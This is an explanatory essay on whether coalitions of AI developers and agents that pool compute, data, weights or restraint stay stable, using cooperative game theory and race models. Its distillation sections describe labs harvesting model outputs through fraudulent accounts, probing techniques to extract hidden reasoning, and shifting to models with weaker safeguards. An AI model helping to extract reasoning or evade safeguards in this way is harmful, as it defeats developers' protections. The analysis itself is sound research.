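# Whether Coalitions of AI Developers and AI Agents Hold Together When They Pool Resources

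## What makes a coalition stable, and what AI developers and agents pool

Cooperative game theory studies what a group of players can achieve by acting together and how they might share the result. Researchers have applied it to voting bodies, shared costs and the division of a team's earnings. For artificial intelligence, its main question is whether several developers or AI agents that pool their resources can divide the gains so that nobody does better by leaving.

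The players are frontier developers, which are the companies and state projects that train the most capable AI models, and AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue tasks and make deals with little human direction. Developers already depend on each other's resources on a large scale. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, rents computing hardware to xAI's competitors, and one of them, Anthropic, pays about $3.1 billion a month, according to New York Times reporting summarized in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026). Theorists considered agents earlier than one might expect. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core*, had in mind software that negotiates for real-world parties, such as delivery companies that could save money by pooling their trucks.

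### The core

A coalition is any group S drawn from a set N of players, from a single player up to the grand coalition of all players. Each coalition has a worth, v(S), which is the total value its members can secure without the other players. In the simplest version of the theory, members can transfer this value among themselves one for one, like money.

Suppose the grand coalition forms and its members agree on a division of v(N). Each of them will compare its payoff with its outside option, which is what it would get by leaving, alone or with others. If the members of some group S together receive less than v(S), they can walk out, produce v(S) on their own and split it so that every one of them gains. Game theorists then say that S blocks the division, and they call S a blocking coalition. The core is the set of divisions that no coalition blocks. Written out, a division x belongs to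 the core if

- the payoffs of all players add up to v(N), and
- for every coalition S, the payoffs of its members add up to at least v(S).

The idea is older than game theory. Francis Edgeworth described it in 1881 as "final settlements", and Gillies rediscovered it in 1959 (Serrano, 2007, *Cooperative Games*).

Two players can form a stable coalition if they are worth at least as much together as the sum of what they are worth apart. They can split the surplus any way they like, and neither has a reason to leave. With three players, this condition is no longer enough, because two of them can leave together.

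Take three AI labs, A, B and C. Each is worth 0 alone, any two are worth 60, and all three are worth 100. If a, b and c are their payoffs, the core requires

a + b ≥ 60
a + c ≥ 60
b + c ≥ 60

Adding the three lines counts every lab twice, so 2(a + b + c) ≥ 180, and the labs need at least 90 to satisfy every pair. They have 100, so the core is not empty. An equal split, for example, gives each lab 33⅓ and each pair 66⅔, more than the 60 a pair could make by leaving. Unequal splits can also be stable. Any two labs must get at least 60 between them, so a division of the 100 is stable as long as no lab takes more than 40. A split of 40, 40, 20 meets this limit, but under a split of 50, 25, 25, the two labs with 25 could leave and have 10 more to share.

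If the labs get better at working in pairs, so that any two are worth 70, the same addition gives a required total of 105, but there is only 100 to divide. Whatever the division, some pair gets less than 70 and gains by leaving. Suppose A and B leave and take 35 each. C then has nothing, so it can offer A 45 and keep 25. That leaves B with nothing, so B can offer C an even split of 70, which C prefers to its 25. Each arrangement in this sequence can be broken by another offer. The pool may therefore not last, even though the three labs together produce 30 more than any pair plus the lab it leaves behind.

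### The general test

The adding-up argument works for any number of players, with one refinement. Give each coalition S a weight w(S) between 0 and 1, chosen so that for every player the weights of the coalitions it belongs to add up to exactly 1. Serrano reads the weights as time: each player has one unit of it to spread over different coalitions, and all members of a coalition give it the same fraction. A game is balanced if no such timetable produces more than the grand coalition does:

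Σ w(S) v(S) ≤ v(N), for every such choice of weights.

The Bondareva-Shapley theorem, which Olga Bondareva published in 1963 and Lloyd Shapley in 1967, states that the core is non-empty if and only if the game is balanced. To check this in the three-lab example, suppose each lab spends half its time with each of the other two. If a pair produces 60 working full time, the three pairs produce 3 × ½ × 60 = 90 at half time. This is less than the 100 that all three labs produce together, so the core is non-empty. At 70 per pair the total rises to 105, and the core is empty.

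In one half of the proof, if x is in the core, then the members of every coalition S together receive at least v(S). Multiplying each of these inequalities by w(S) and adding them up gives every player's payoff a total weight of 1, so the payoffs sum to v(N). The weighted sum of the v(S) is therefore at most v(N), which means the game is balanced. The other half uses linear programming. The smallest total that would satisfy every coalition and the most that any timetable can produce are the optimal values of two dual problems, so they are equal.

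The weights need not be equal. *On Market Games* (Shapley and Shubik, 1968) gives a four-player case that fits one cloud company and three developers. Each pair of the cloud company and one developer gets a weight of ⅓, and the group of three developers gets ⅔. If each pair is worth 60 and the three developers together are also worth 60, the weighted values add up to 20 + 20 + 20 + 40 = 100. If all four together are worth less than 100, no contract among them can satisfy everyone.

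Some games pass the test automatically. A game is convex if a player adds at least as much to a large coalition as to any smaller coalition inside it:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≤ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T), whenever T contains S and i is in neither.

*Notes on N-Person Games VII* (Shapley, 1965) worked out the structure of the core in such games, and *Cores of Convex Games* (Oyama, 2023) proves in a few lines that the core is never empty. In the proof, players arrive one at a time, in any order, and each receives the value it adds on arrival, so the payoffs sum to v(N). When a member of any group S arrives, the members of S who come before it in the order are already there, usually along with some players outside S. By convexity, the new arrival adds at least as much as it would have added to those earlier members of S alone. The payoffs to S therefore total at least v(S), and S has no reason to leave.

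Convexity is more than stability needs. With 100 for all three labs and 0 for one, the cases look like this:

| Worth of any pair | Added by the third lab | Total needed to satisfy all pairs | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 75 | not empty (convex game) |
| 60 | 40 | 90 | not empty (game not convex) |
| 70 | 30 | 105 | empty |

The core disappears once a pair is worth more than 66⅔.

There is little reason to expect AI pools to be convex. One lab's chips and another lab's data can make each other more valuable, but a second lab with equally good chips adds little. The same problem arises in teams of AI agents. Eslami (2026), in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, models language-model agents that pool skills such as coding, search and verification, and treats diminishing returns as the natural case, with a second verifier adding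 less than the first. The guarantee that convex games have a core then doesn't carry over, and Eslami leaves open whether such teams have one. In Eslami's simulation, a rule that called in only agents that added net value used about 2 of 8 on average and reached 99.5% of the best attainable net value. Calling in all eight and letting everyone message everyone reached 38.8%. The simulation is synthetic and has redundancy among agents built in, so the exact figures mean little for real systems, but the result is a reason not to assume that the grand coalition is the one worth forming.

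When the core is empty, the least core is the set of divisions that come closest to stability. These divisions minimize the most that any coalition could gain by leaving. In the three-lab example where each pair is worth 70, the least core contains only the equal split, from which a pair gains 3⅓ by leaving.

The three labs stay together if leaving would cost a pair more than 3⅓ in legal fees and lost time. In *Toward a Sustainable Federated Learning Ecosystem*, Ni, Li and colleagues (2026) propose the least core as a payment rule for federated learning, in which participants train a shared model without sharing their raw data.

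### Compute, data, weights and restraint

So far v(S) has been a given number. Where it comes from, and whether it changes once pooling begins, depends on what members contribute and what they can take with them if they leave.

Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run models, stays with its owner. Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026) describes a lease of roughly 110,000 chips that runs from October 2026 through June 2029 and would total about $30 billion at a constant monthly rate. SpaceX keeps the chips when the lease ends, though Google keeps whatever it has trained on them.

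Stability is easiest to guarantee with resources of this sort. Shapley and Shubik proved that if traders exchange divisible goods for money, and none of them gets increasing returns from extra goods, the game among them or any subset of them has a non-empty core. Owen (1975) proved in *On the core of linear production games* that the core is also non-empty when players pool inputs to make products that sell at a given price. Owen's method is to price each input at the value one more unit would add to the pool's output, and to pay each owner accordingly.

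For example, let one unit of chips and one unit of electricity together yield a service that sells for 10. Lab A owns 8 units of chips, lab B owns 4 of chips and 2 of electricity, and lab C owns 6 of electricity. The pool has 12 units of chips but only 8 of electricity, so it earns 80. Another chip would add nothing and another unit of electricity would add 10. At those prices A receives 0, B 20 and C 60. Nobody can improve on this by leaving: A and C on their own would earn 60, exactly what they have. So the division is stable, even though the lab with the most chips gets nothing for them. (Paying 20, 20 and 40 would be stable too. The core often leaves a good deal to bargaining.)

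*Reusing Spare Vehicle Computing Capacity (2026)* applies the balancedness test to a pool of idle vehicle computers run together with a network operator, and finds that the core is not empty. The balancedness inequality holds with equality, which is enough for stability, but any rise in what a subgroup could earn by itself would empty the core.

Frontier training may also fail the divisibility condition. Suppose three labs own equal clusters, and the only valuable project is one very large training run that needs two clusters and is worth 100. Any pair can do the run without the third lab, so a stable split must give each pair at least 100. Since each lab belongs to two of the three pairs, the payoffs must total at least 150, but only 100 is available. This is the majority voting game that Serrano uses to show an empty core, with clusters in place of votes. Compute is safe to lend in the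 sense that it comes back, but a coalition that pools it can still break up if all the value is in one indivisible project.

Data are different because the giver keeps the dataset after sharing it. Economists call such goods non-rival. In *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets*, Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) point out that the technical gain from sharing is largest between close competitors, since their data bear on the same prediction problems.

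The stability of a data-pooling coalition depends heavily on how much data each player already has. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, work through a case in which three players, such as hospitals, each estimate an average for their own population. Pooling reduces random error but introduces bias, because the populations differ. With 5 samples each, a player's expected error is 2 alone, 1.5 in a pair and 1.3 in a group of three, so everyone pools. With 25 samples each, it is 0.4 alone, 0.7 in a pair and 0.8 in the full group, so nobody does. If two players have 5 samples each and the third has 25, the large player's error is 0.41 in the full group and 0.40 alone. It could reduce its error to 0.39 by pairing with one small player, but that player's error would then be 1.72, compared with 1.5 if the two small players paired with each other. The only stable arrangement is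 for the two small players to pool and the large one to stay alone. The model doesn't include payments, so the small players cannot pay the large one to stay in the group. Frontier developers can pay each other, and a data-rich developer would presumably insist on being paid.

Song, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges*, add a cost of sharing and prove that a stable exchange always exists if additional data bring diminishing benefits and each further portion shared costs the giver at least as much as the last. They also construct cases with no stable exchange when either condition fails. Their model assumes that nobody can pass on data received from others. Recipients receive only gradients, the numerical corrections produced by training on the giver's data, and never hold the records. If a recipient does hold the records, the giver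 cannot get them back by ending the agreement.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, condense an enormous amount of compute and data into files that a departing partner can easily copy. People who learn know-how from the pool, such as a training method that works, keep it when they leave. A lab that was worth 0 alone before the pool formed may therefore be worth a good deal alone the day after, so sharing changes the outside options that the members used to decide how to divide the pool's value.

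*To Achieve Truly Generalist Models, We Need to Incentivize Collaboration* proposes that the holders of data, weights, compute and users combine their specialised models and share the revenue by rules modelled on the Shapley value. The Shapley value pays each player the average of what it adds over all possible orders of joining the coalition. This is a reasonable way to divide revenue fairly, but the coalition may still be unstable. In the three-lab example, each lab's Shapley value is 33⅓ whether pairs are worth 60 or 70. If pairs are worth 70, any two labs would leave, because their shares total only 66⅔. The Shapley value is certain to lie in the core only in special cases, such as convex games.

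Developers who pool restraint, for example by agreeing to delay a risky training run, share no chips, files or methods, so a developer that leaves has nothing to take with it. But it still benefits from the others' delay, as does a developer that never signed. A lab that leaves a compute pool loses access to what its partners own, whereas a lab's outside option under a restraint agreement improves the more faithfully the others hold back.

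### Where AI strains the basic model

Restraint breaks the assumption behind v(S) that a coalition's worth is the same whatever outsiders do. Serrano explicitly sets such effects aside. Conitzer and Sandholm mention that v(S) can remain a single number if it is read as what the members can guarantee themselves no matter how everyone else behaves. For labs that compete for the same customers, that guarantee may be very low, and then some coalitions that count as stable under the core would break up in practice.

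The model also assumes a fixed list of players. xAI merged with SpaceX in February 2026 (Alderson 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*), and within months the merged company was supplying computing capacity to both Anthropic and Google. The list is even less fixed with AI agents, since an operator can start another copy of an agent whenever an extra player would be to its advantage.

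A coalition's worth also changes over time. Alderson connects Anthropic's agreement with xAI, announced in May 2026, to a shortage so severe that Anthropic was restricting its subscribers' use at peak hours. A partnership that is valuable during a shortage is worth less once the customer's own data centres open, and a division that nobody blocked at signing may then no longer hold.

A coalition's stability also depends on whether its agreements can be enforced. Cooperative game theory assumes "fully-binding contracts" (Gemp, Mao and colleagues, 2024, *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling*). This is plausible for a lease on chips, but much less plausible for a promise to forget a training method, or for a pact between an American company and a Chinese state project, which answer to no common court. Without an enforcer, a pact must be self-enforcing, meaning that no member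 gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

An empty core suggests that a coalition is fragile, meaning that it breaks up because some members gain by leaving. But a coalition that holds together can be bad for those outside it. In the earlier example of three labs, where each pair can get 70, A and B might sign a contract that rules out any later offer from C. Their coalition would then last, with 70 between them and 0 for C. If their lead also made it harder for C to catch up, the coalition would be entrenching. For any group of AI developers or agents that pools resources, we therefore need to find out whether the coalition holds and, if it does, whom it shuts out.

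## Members who leave with what was pooled

Once labs have shared weights or training methods, each can leave and keep some of what the pool made. The leakage share, L, is the fraction of the pool's value that a member keeps after leaving. In the three-lab example, each lab alone is worth 100L.

The pool therefore has to give each lab at least 100L, or 300L in total, but it has only 100 to divide. This is possible only if L is at most one third. Above that, the core is empty. At L = 0.4, for example, the three labs would need 120 in total, and any division of the 100 gives at least one lab 33⅓ or less while it holds a copy worth 40. When L is at most one third, an equal split satisfies every lab, and also every pair as long as pairs are still worth 60.

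The same calculation for n members gives a threshold of 1/n, so a pool of six breaks up once a member who leaves can keep more than a sixth of the pool's value. A bigger pool may well produce a more valuable model, but each member's share of it is smaller, while a member who copies the file still gets the whole model.

Even for three labs, one third may be too high. Two labs can make 60 without copying anything. If they leave together and keep a fraction L of the 40 that the third lab added, they have 60 + 40L. The core is empty when a pair is worth more than 66⅔, which happens here once L exceeds one sixth.

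Labs can be better off separating even when the core is empty. At L = 0.4, three labs that separate hold copies worth 120 in total, 20 more than the pool. The sensible plan would be to build the model together and then separate, and a contract to do so gives each lab 40.

Breaking up wastes value if the copies compete. Suppose a copy earns 40 for a lab that leaves alone, but only 20 for each lab once all three sell the same model. Each lab prefers 40 to its 33⅓ share, but if all three leave, they earn 60 in total instead of 100. Value is also lost if the prospect of copying stops anyone from building the model. Suppose the training run costs 60, each lab's copy would earn 40, and a lab that pays for the run cannot stop the other two from copying. That lab would lose 20, so no lab pays, even though the three copies would earn 120 in total. If the labs split the cost, each pays 20 and makes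 a net gain of 20.

### Leaving, copying and holding back

Outsiders can copy the pool's model without ever joining, which is a different problem from a member leaving with a copy. They usually do this by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of its abilities. A contract might restrain a member, but it doesn't bind an outsider who never signed it. Members can also resign and distill the model from outside. If anyone can make 35 this way, three members would need at least 105 between them to be satisfied with staying, so a pool with 100 to divide can't satisfy them all, however well its files are guarded.

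A member can also stay, draw its full share and put in less than it promised. The worth v(S) takes for granted that the members of S contribute everything they have. Suppose an hour of chip time costs its owner 1 and adds 2 to a pool that three labs share equally. The owner gets back ⅔ and keeps the hour for itself, although the three labs together would have gained 1. (Pacts to hold back on AI development have a free-rider problem of their own.)

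*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) proposes that participants earn credentials for using the finished model in proportion to the compute they contribute. This is workable for compute because members can count chip hours, but it is much harder to tell whether a lab has contributed its best training method.

### Research that leaks anyway

Economists who study research joint ventures, in which competing firms do research together, have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from leakage. In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin (1988) considered two firms that first do research and then compete on sales. An amount of research x lowers a firm's own unit cost by x and its rival's by βx, where the spillover β lies between 0 and 1. If research costs x² and demand falls one for one with price,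 firm 1 earns

[(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂]² / 9 − x₁²

where a is the price at which demand vanishes and A is the unit cost before any research.

The rival's research enters through the term (2β − 1)x₂. Each unit of it lowers firm 1's cost by β, which counts double in the formula, and the rival's own cost by 1. So the rival's research hurts firm 1 when β is below one half and helps it when β is above. Firms ignore this effect on each other when they set their research budgets separately. If they set the budgets jointly but still compete on sales, they take it into account, and they do more research exactly when β exceeds one half.

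With a − A = 100, the model gives these figures for each firm:

| Spillover β | Research, separate budgets | Research, joint budgets | Cost reduction, separate | Cost reduction, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26.3 | 15.9 | 31.6 | 19.0 |
| 0.8 | 17.5 | 31.3 | 31.6 | 56.3 |
| 1 | 14.3 | 40.0 | 28.6 | 80.0 |

Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, let firms choose to share their results fully. They found that sharing works best when the firms also set their budgets jointly, and that sharing with separate budgets slows progress. The last row of the table shows the same pattern, as full sharing with separate budgets cuts costs by 28.6, less than at a spillover of 0.2, because each firm leaves the research to the other.

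Under a joint budget, each firm is again tempted to do less research than agreed. With β = 1 and both firms doing 40 units of research, each earns 2,000. If one firm secretly cuts its research to 17.5, it earns 2,450 and its partner earns 1,156, less than the 1,633 each would have earned without an agreement. The case for cooperation therefore depends on whether the partners can check each other's research spending.

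The spillover β measures what passes between rivals whether or not they cooperate, so a firm that quits the venture still receives it. The partners can't stop this spillover, but if they cooperate, the leader of each project is at least rewarded for what it gives away. The leakage share L measures what a lab can take only because it was in the pool, so a pool that raises L creates the outside option that breaks it up. Distillation is like β because it happens without a pool. But the joint-venture models assume two equal firms that learn from each other, whereas distillation mostly passes knowledge from the leading developer to those behind it. The leader has little to learn in return, so it would have to be compensated with money.

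### Distillation in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the labs used proxy services, which resell access through networks of fake accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was collecting exchanges, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

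By September the figures were more than ten times as large. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Much of this traffic was meant to extract the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which is valuable training material that Anthropic tries to keep hidden. One lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning, and then used those that worked in a larger campaign.

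Anthropic is both the injured party and a competitor, so its account needs some outside support. In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), provided some in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They name six firms, five of which Anthropic also names, and call distillation the core of these firms' development strategy. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, disagrees with the accusations. He told Chen and Zhang (2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*) that distillation is common across the industry and that the accusations are meant to hold China back. SenseTime is one of the seven labs that Anthropic accuses. Distillation also happens outside China. Elon Musk testified in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without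 Panic*).

None of these counts is a leakage share. Sokhansanj argues that nobody knows how much distillation contributes to the models trained with it, and points to DeepSeek, which had built one of China's strongest models with only 150,000 exchanges on record. Anthropic has since reported 12.1 million, which weakens that example, but the objection also applies to the other labs. Anthropic reports only that, in its own research, fewer exchanges than these labs collected significantly improved skills such as coding.

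Copying a model also takes resources, since the quality of the copy depends on the compute available for training as well as the number of outputs collected, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*. Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. If distillation keeps the gap that small, the value of a copy depends on how much extra customers will pay for the newest model. For some uses they may pay very little extra, and the leakage share would then be high.

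### Why rivals share attack data and keep their models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now exchange information to catch distillers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). They do so through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Anthropic confirmed in its February account that it shares technical indicators with other labs, and said that some of those labs had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The exchange builds on an agreement that the Forum's member firms signed in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The examples given there include jailbreaks and the identity of possible attackers, but not model weights.

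The leakage share explains much of this. A lab that left the Forum tomorrow could take a list of suspicious accounts and payment patterns, but it couldn't train a competing model on the list, which would soon be out of date. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* announces plans to share information with frontier AI companies outside the Forum, which members would be unlikely to accept if the information gave a rival much of an advantage.

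Attack data probably also become more useful with each firm that joins. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe how distillers spread their requests over several providers so that none of them sees the whole campaign. Suppose firms detect campaigns by matching records in pairs, and each matched pair is worth 10. The second firm to join then creates one pair, adding 10, and the third creates two more, adding 20. Because each firm adds more than the one before, the game is convex and its core is not empty, whereas a coalition that pools resources to build models may have an empty core.

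The labs also have a common interest in each other's defences, because protecting one model does little good if a distiller can get similar skills from another. Anthropic says the Chinese lab Zhipu tried to distil cybersecurity skills from Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, and gave up because the safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and to another US lab's leading model, because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker.

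*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter labs from working together, even on safety. The concerns it lists include limits on output, market allocation and the exchange of competitively sensitive information. A frontier model that the three biggest US developers built and sold together would raise all of these, while sharing a list of fraudulent accounts raises few. Sokhansanj proposes an antitrust exemption for sharing information about distillers, which would further reduce the legal risk of sharing such a list but would not protect joint models.

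Members can still weaken an exchange like this by reading the others' reports without filing any of their own. The Forum's agreement is voluntary, and a lab that reports an attack also admits that someone got past its defenses.

### Keeping the model in the pool

An exit fee is the most direct remedy. With L = 0.5, a lab that leaves an equal split gets 50 instead of 33⅓, so a fee of 16⅔ removes the gain. In general, the fee has to be at least 100(L − ⅓). It is hard to collect because the pool has to show that the leaver is using what it took, and a court has to be able to make the leaver pay. If each lab puts down a deposit at the start, the pool already has the money, but it still has to prove this use.

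Staged access gives members something to lose. Suppose the pool plans a series of models, each worth 100, and a lab that leaves gets no part in the later ones. With L = 0.5, a lab that leaves after one model gains 16⅔ but loses the 33⅓ it would have received from the next. So the labs stay as long as another model is coming. But if everyone knows which model is the last, they will all leave with that one. Nobody then has anything to lose by leaving one model earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each model before that.

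A developer can also restrict who gets access to its best model. By September Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it keeps from the general public. But a developer that does this gives up revenue from the customers it excludes.

Alternatively, one member can host the model while the others send it requests without holding the weights. The others still see the model's outputs, which are all they need to distill it. Cryptography doesn't prevent this. Under the joint training method in *Pencil* (2024), the owner of the data learns nothing useful about the weights except the model's outputs on that data, but those are enough to train on. The host has everything, including the weights. No stable division of the three-lab pool gives any lab more than 40, so if the host could earn more than that alone, the core would be empty.

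In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) try to do without a host. They work at Pluralis Research, a company that develops ways for many parties to train a model together over the internet. The participants split the model into consecutive blocks of layers, and no participant holds all of them. But someone could still collect every block by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names.

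So the participants keep changing the blocks. Let V be the last weight matrix of one block and U the first of the next, so that data pass through the product VU. For example, every 30 seconds the holder of V draws a random invertible matrix T, replaces V with VT and sends T to the holder of U, who replaces U with T⁻¹U. Both then delete T. The product is still VU, so the model's output doesn't change, but multiplying a V saved at noon by a U saved at one o'clock no longer gives that product.

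Suppose a model has seven blocks that each run in ten copies, and an attacker controls one in a thousand of the machines. By the paper's approximate formulas, the attacker could expect to collect all seven blocks after about a hundred reassignments if the blocks never changed. If the blocks change every 30 seconds, the chance of getting a matching set within a year is roughly 1 in 40,000. But the formulas assume many small participants, and changing the blocks does not protect against a lab that supplies a third of the machines. A pool of three known labs would do better to give each lab a fixed part of the model.

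An attacker with a full set of mismatched blocks can still try to repair them with further training. Long and colleagues measure the defence by an excludability ratio, which is the compute needed to produce an equivalent model outside the pool divided by the compute used to train the original. In their tests on a language model with about a billion parameters, repair took at least 60% of the compute of training from scratch. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* had set the requirement at more than 100%.

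Repair that costs 60% as much as training from scratch deters members from leaving only while training is expensive enough. Suppose a copy would earn a leaver 50 and training from scratch costs 60, so no lab would build the model alone. Repair then costs 36 and the leaver keeps 14, well below the 33⅓ it gets by staying. The leakage share falls from 0.5 to 0.14. If training the same model later costs only 25, repair costs 15 and the leaver keeps 35, which is more than it gets by staying, so it leaves.

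The 60% may also be too high. Long and colleagues treated every layer as a separate block, so the attacker had to repair every joint between layers. Pluralis-8B, which participants trained in a public run over the internet, has 32 layers in only seven blocks (*Agora*, 2026). An attacker would have fewer joints to repair and might need less compute.

The slowdown looks modest, at about 3% when the model answers and 1.6% in training. Those figures come from simulations on a single machine, and the training tests used small models. A more serious drawback, which Long and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody can inspect the full weights for safety problems or disable them. The design also doesn't prevent distillation, because the pool has to sell the model's outputs to earn anything from it.

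## When being ahead is what pays

A better model usually has some value to its owner regardless of what other labs have. But developers also care about rank. A state may want stronger AI than its rival has, and a company may want to sell the model that customers choose first. These are relative payoffs, which depend on being ahead of rivals.

If only rank counts, whatever one group gains, the others lose. A game is constant-sum if any coalition and the players outside it always share the same total:

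v(S) + v(N∖S) = v(N), for every coalition S.

A constant-sum game has an empty core whenever the players can get more together than the sum of what each can get alone. To prove this, suppose some division is in the core. Player i gets at least v(i), the amount i can secure alone. The other players together get at least what they could secure by leaving, which in a constant-sum game is v(N) − v(i). That leaves at most v(i) for player i, who therefore gets exactly v(i). The same is true of every player, so the payoffs add up to the sum of the v(i). But they also have to add up to v(N), which is larger, so no such division exists.

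The problem arises only with three or more players, because two players in a constant-sum game have no surplus to divide. Suppose labs A, B and C compete for a prize of 100 that any two can win together, while a lab alone gets nothing. This is the same game as the one with three equal clusters and a single valuable training run, so its core is empty.

It doesn't matter that nobody is ahead in a pool of all three. If labs that tie get 0 each, and a pair that leaves gains a total of 33⅓ from the third lab, then adding 33⅓ to each lab's payoff gives the game above. Adding the same fixed amount to everyone's payoff doesn't change who wants to leave.

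The core would no longer be empty if one player had a veto, meaning that no coalition could win without it. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham state in *The Core* that, in games where a coalition wins either everything or nothing, the core is empty exactly when no player has a veto. If A owned the only chips good enough for the job, B and C could not win without A. The pool would then be stable, but only if A got all 100 and the other two got nothing.

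### How much rivalry a pool can stand

Few developers care only about rank. Let w be the weight that labs give to relative payoffs, and 1 − w the weight they give to what they can make. In the three-lab example, a pair can make 60, and it takes the whole 100 if only rank counts. It is therefore worth

(1 − w) × 60 + w × 100 = 60 + 40w.

A lab alone is still worth 0, and all three together are still worth 100. The core is empty when a pair is worth more than 66⅔, which happens when w is above one sixth. At w = ⅜, a pair is worth 75. *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games* (2015) uses this case to show that the core can be empty even when no merger loses value.

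One sixth is a low limit, and it depends on how much a pair can make without the third lab. If a pair could make only 20, it would be worth 20 + 80w, and the core would still exist at weights up to 7/12. Labs that badly need each other can therefore pool resources despite a good deal of rivalry, but labs with similar chips and methods cannot, because they add little to one another.

### A danger that everyone shares

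The danger of a race can keep rival labs together. Suppose that a split starts a race that ruins all three labs with probability d, and that ruin is worth 0 to each of them. If only rank counts, a pair that leaves expects 100(1 − d) instead of 100. The core is non-empty again once this is no more than 66⅔, which requires d to be at least one third. With a weight of one half on relative payoffs, a pair that leaves expects 80(1 − d), so d only has to be at least one sixth.

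This calculation assumes that the grand coalition of all three labs carries no such risk. If it also has a 10% chance of ending in ruin, it is worth only 90, and d has to reach 40% before the pairs prefer to stay. Labs have much less reason to stay in a pool that builds the same dangerous system than in one that makes the system safer.

In this calculation, ruin is also no worse than losing the race. If each lab instead loses 50 if ruin occurs, a pair that leaves expects 100(1 − d) − 100d, and the threshold falls from one third to one sixth. In either case, the decision depends on how likely the leaving labs think ruin is. Two labs that put the danger at 5% will leave the pool, even if the third lab puts it at 50% and thinks leaving is far too dangerous.

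### When the race is a prisoner's dilemma

An empty core breaks up a pool even if its members can sign binding contracts. The more familiar worry about an AI race is that the rivals can't make binding agreements. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the policy institute RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when the gain comes from being ahead. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each is equally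 likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

If a rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but also brings a loss of c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss. If the loss is larger, neither country wants to be the first to accelerate. For example, suppose first place is worth A = 100, second place is worth B = 20, and x = 0.3. The gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 80 = 16, so mutual restraint is stable once c exceeds 16. If second place is worth 70, c only has to exceed 6. Restraint can therefore last with less fear of AGI when the gap between first and second place is smaller.

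But mutual acceleration is stable in both cases. Once one country accelerates, both incur c anyway, and holding back only lowers the other's chance of coming first. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasize verification, since each country will hold back only if it can see that its rival does too.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar division by another route. Winning the race with an AI that the winner controls is worth W, and losing to such an AI costs the same amount. With probability q the winner loses control, and both sides get the doom payoff D, which is negative. If neither side builds, nothing happens and both get 0. A side that builds while the other pauses therefore expects (1 − q)W + qD. This is below 0, so that pausing is better, once q exceeds

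W / (W + |D|).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is at a 10% probability of doom. Above that, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and to build if it expects the other to build. The essay points out that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement could be stable.

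Whether deterrence works depends heavily on how good winning looks to the people who decide. The essay answers Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50%. His claim would be right for someone who thinks winning is at least as good as doom is bad. A commenter on the essay suggests that some leaders might think this because fast progress could determine whether they personally die of old age or live more or less forever.

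A more basic difference between the two models is what restraint achieves. In the essay, if both sides pause, nobody builds the AI and nobody can lose to it, so how bad losing would be doesn't affect the crossover. Abraham and colleagues assume that one of the two countries will certainly develop AGI. Restraint makes it safer but leaves each country with an even chance of coming second, so the gap between first and second place matters a great deal. The essay's argument is sound for a pact that stops development, but RAND's condition is the better guide for one that only slows it.

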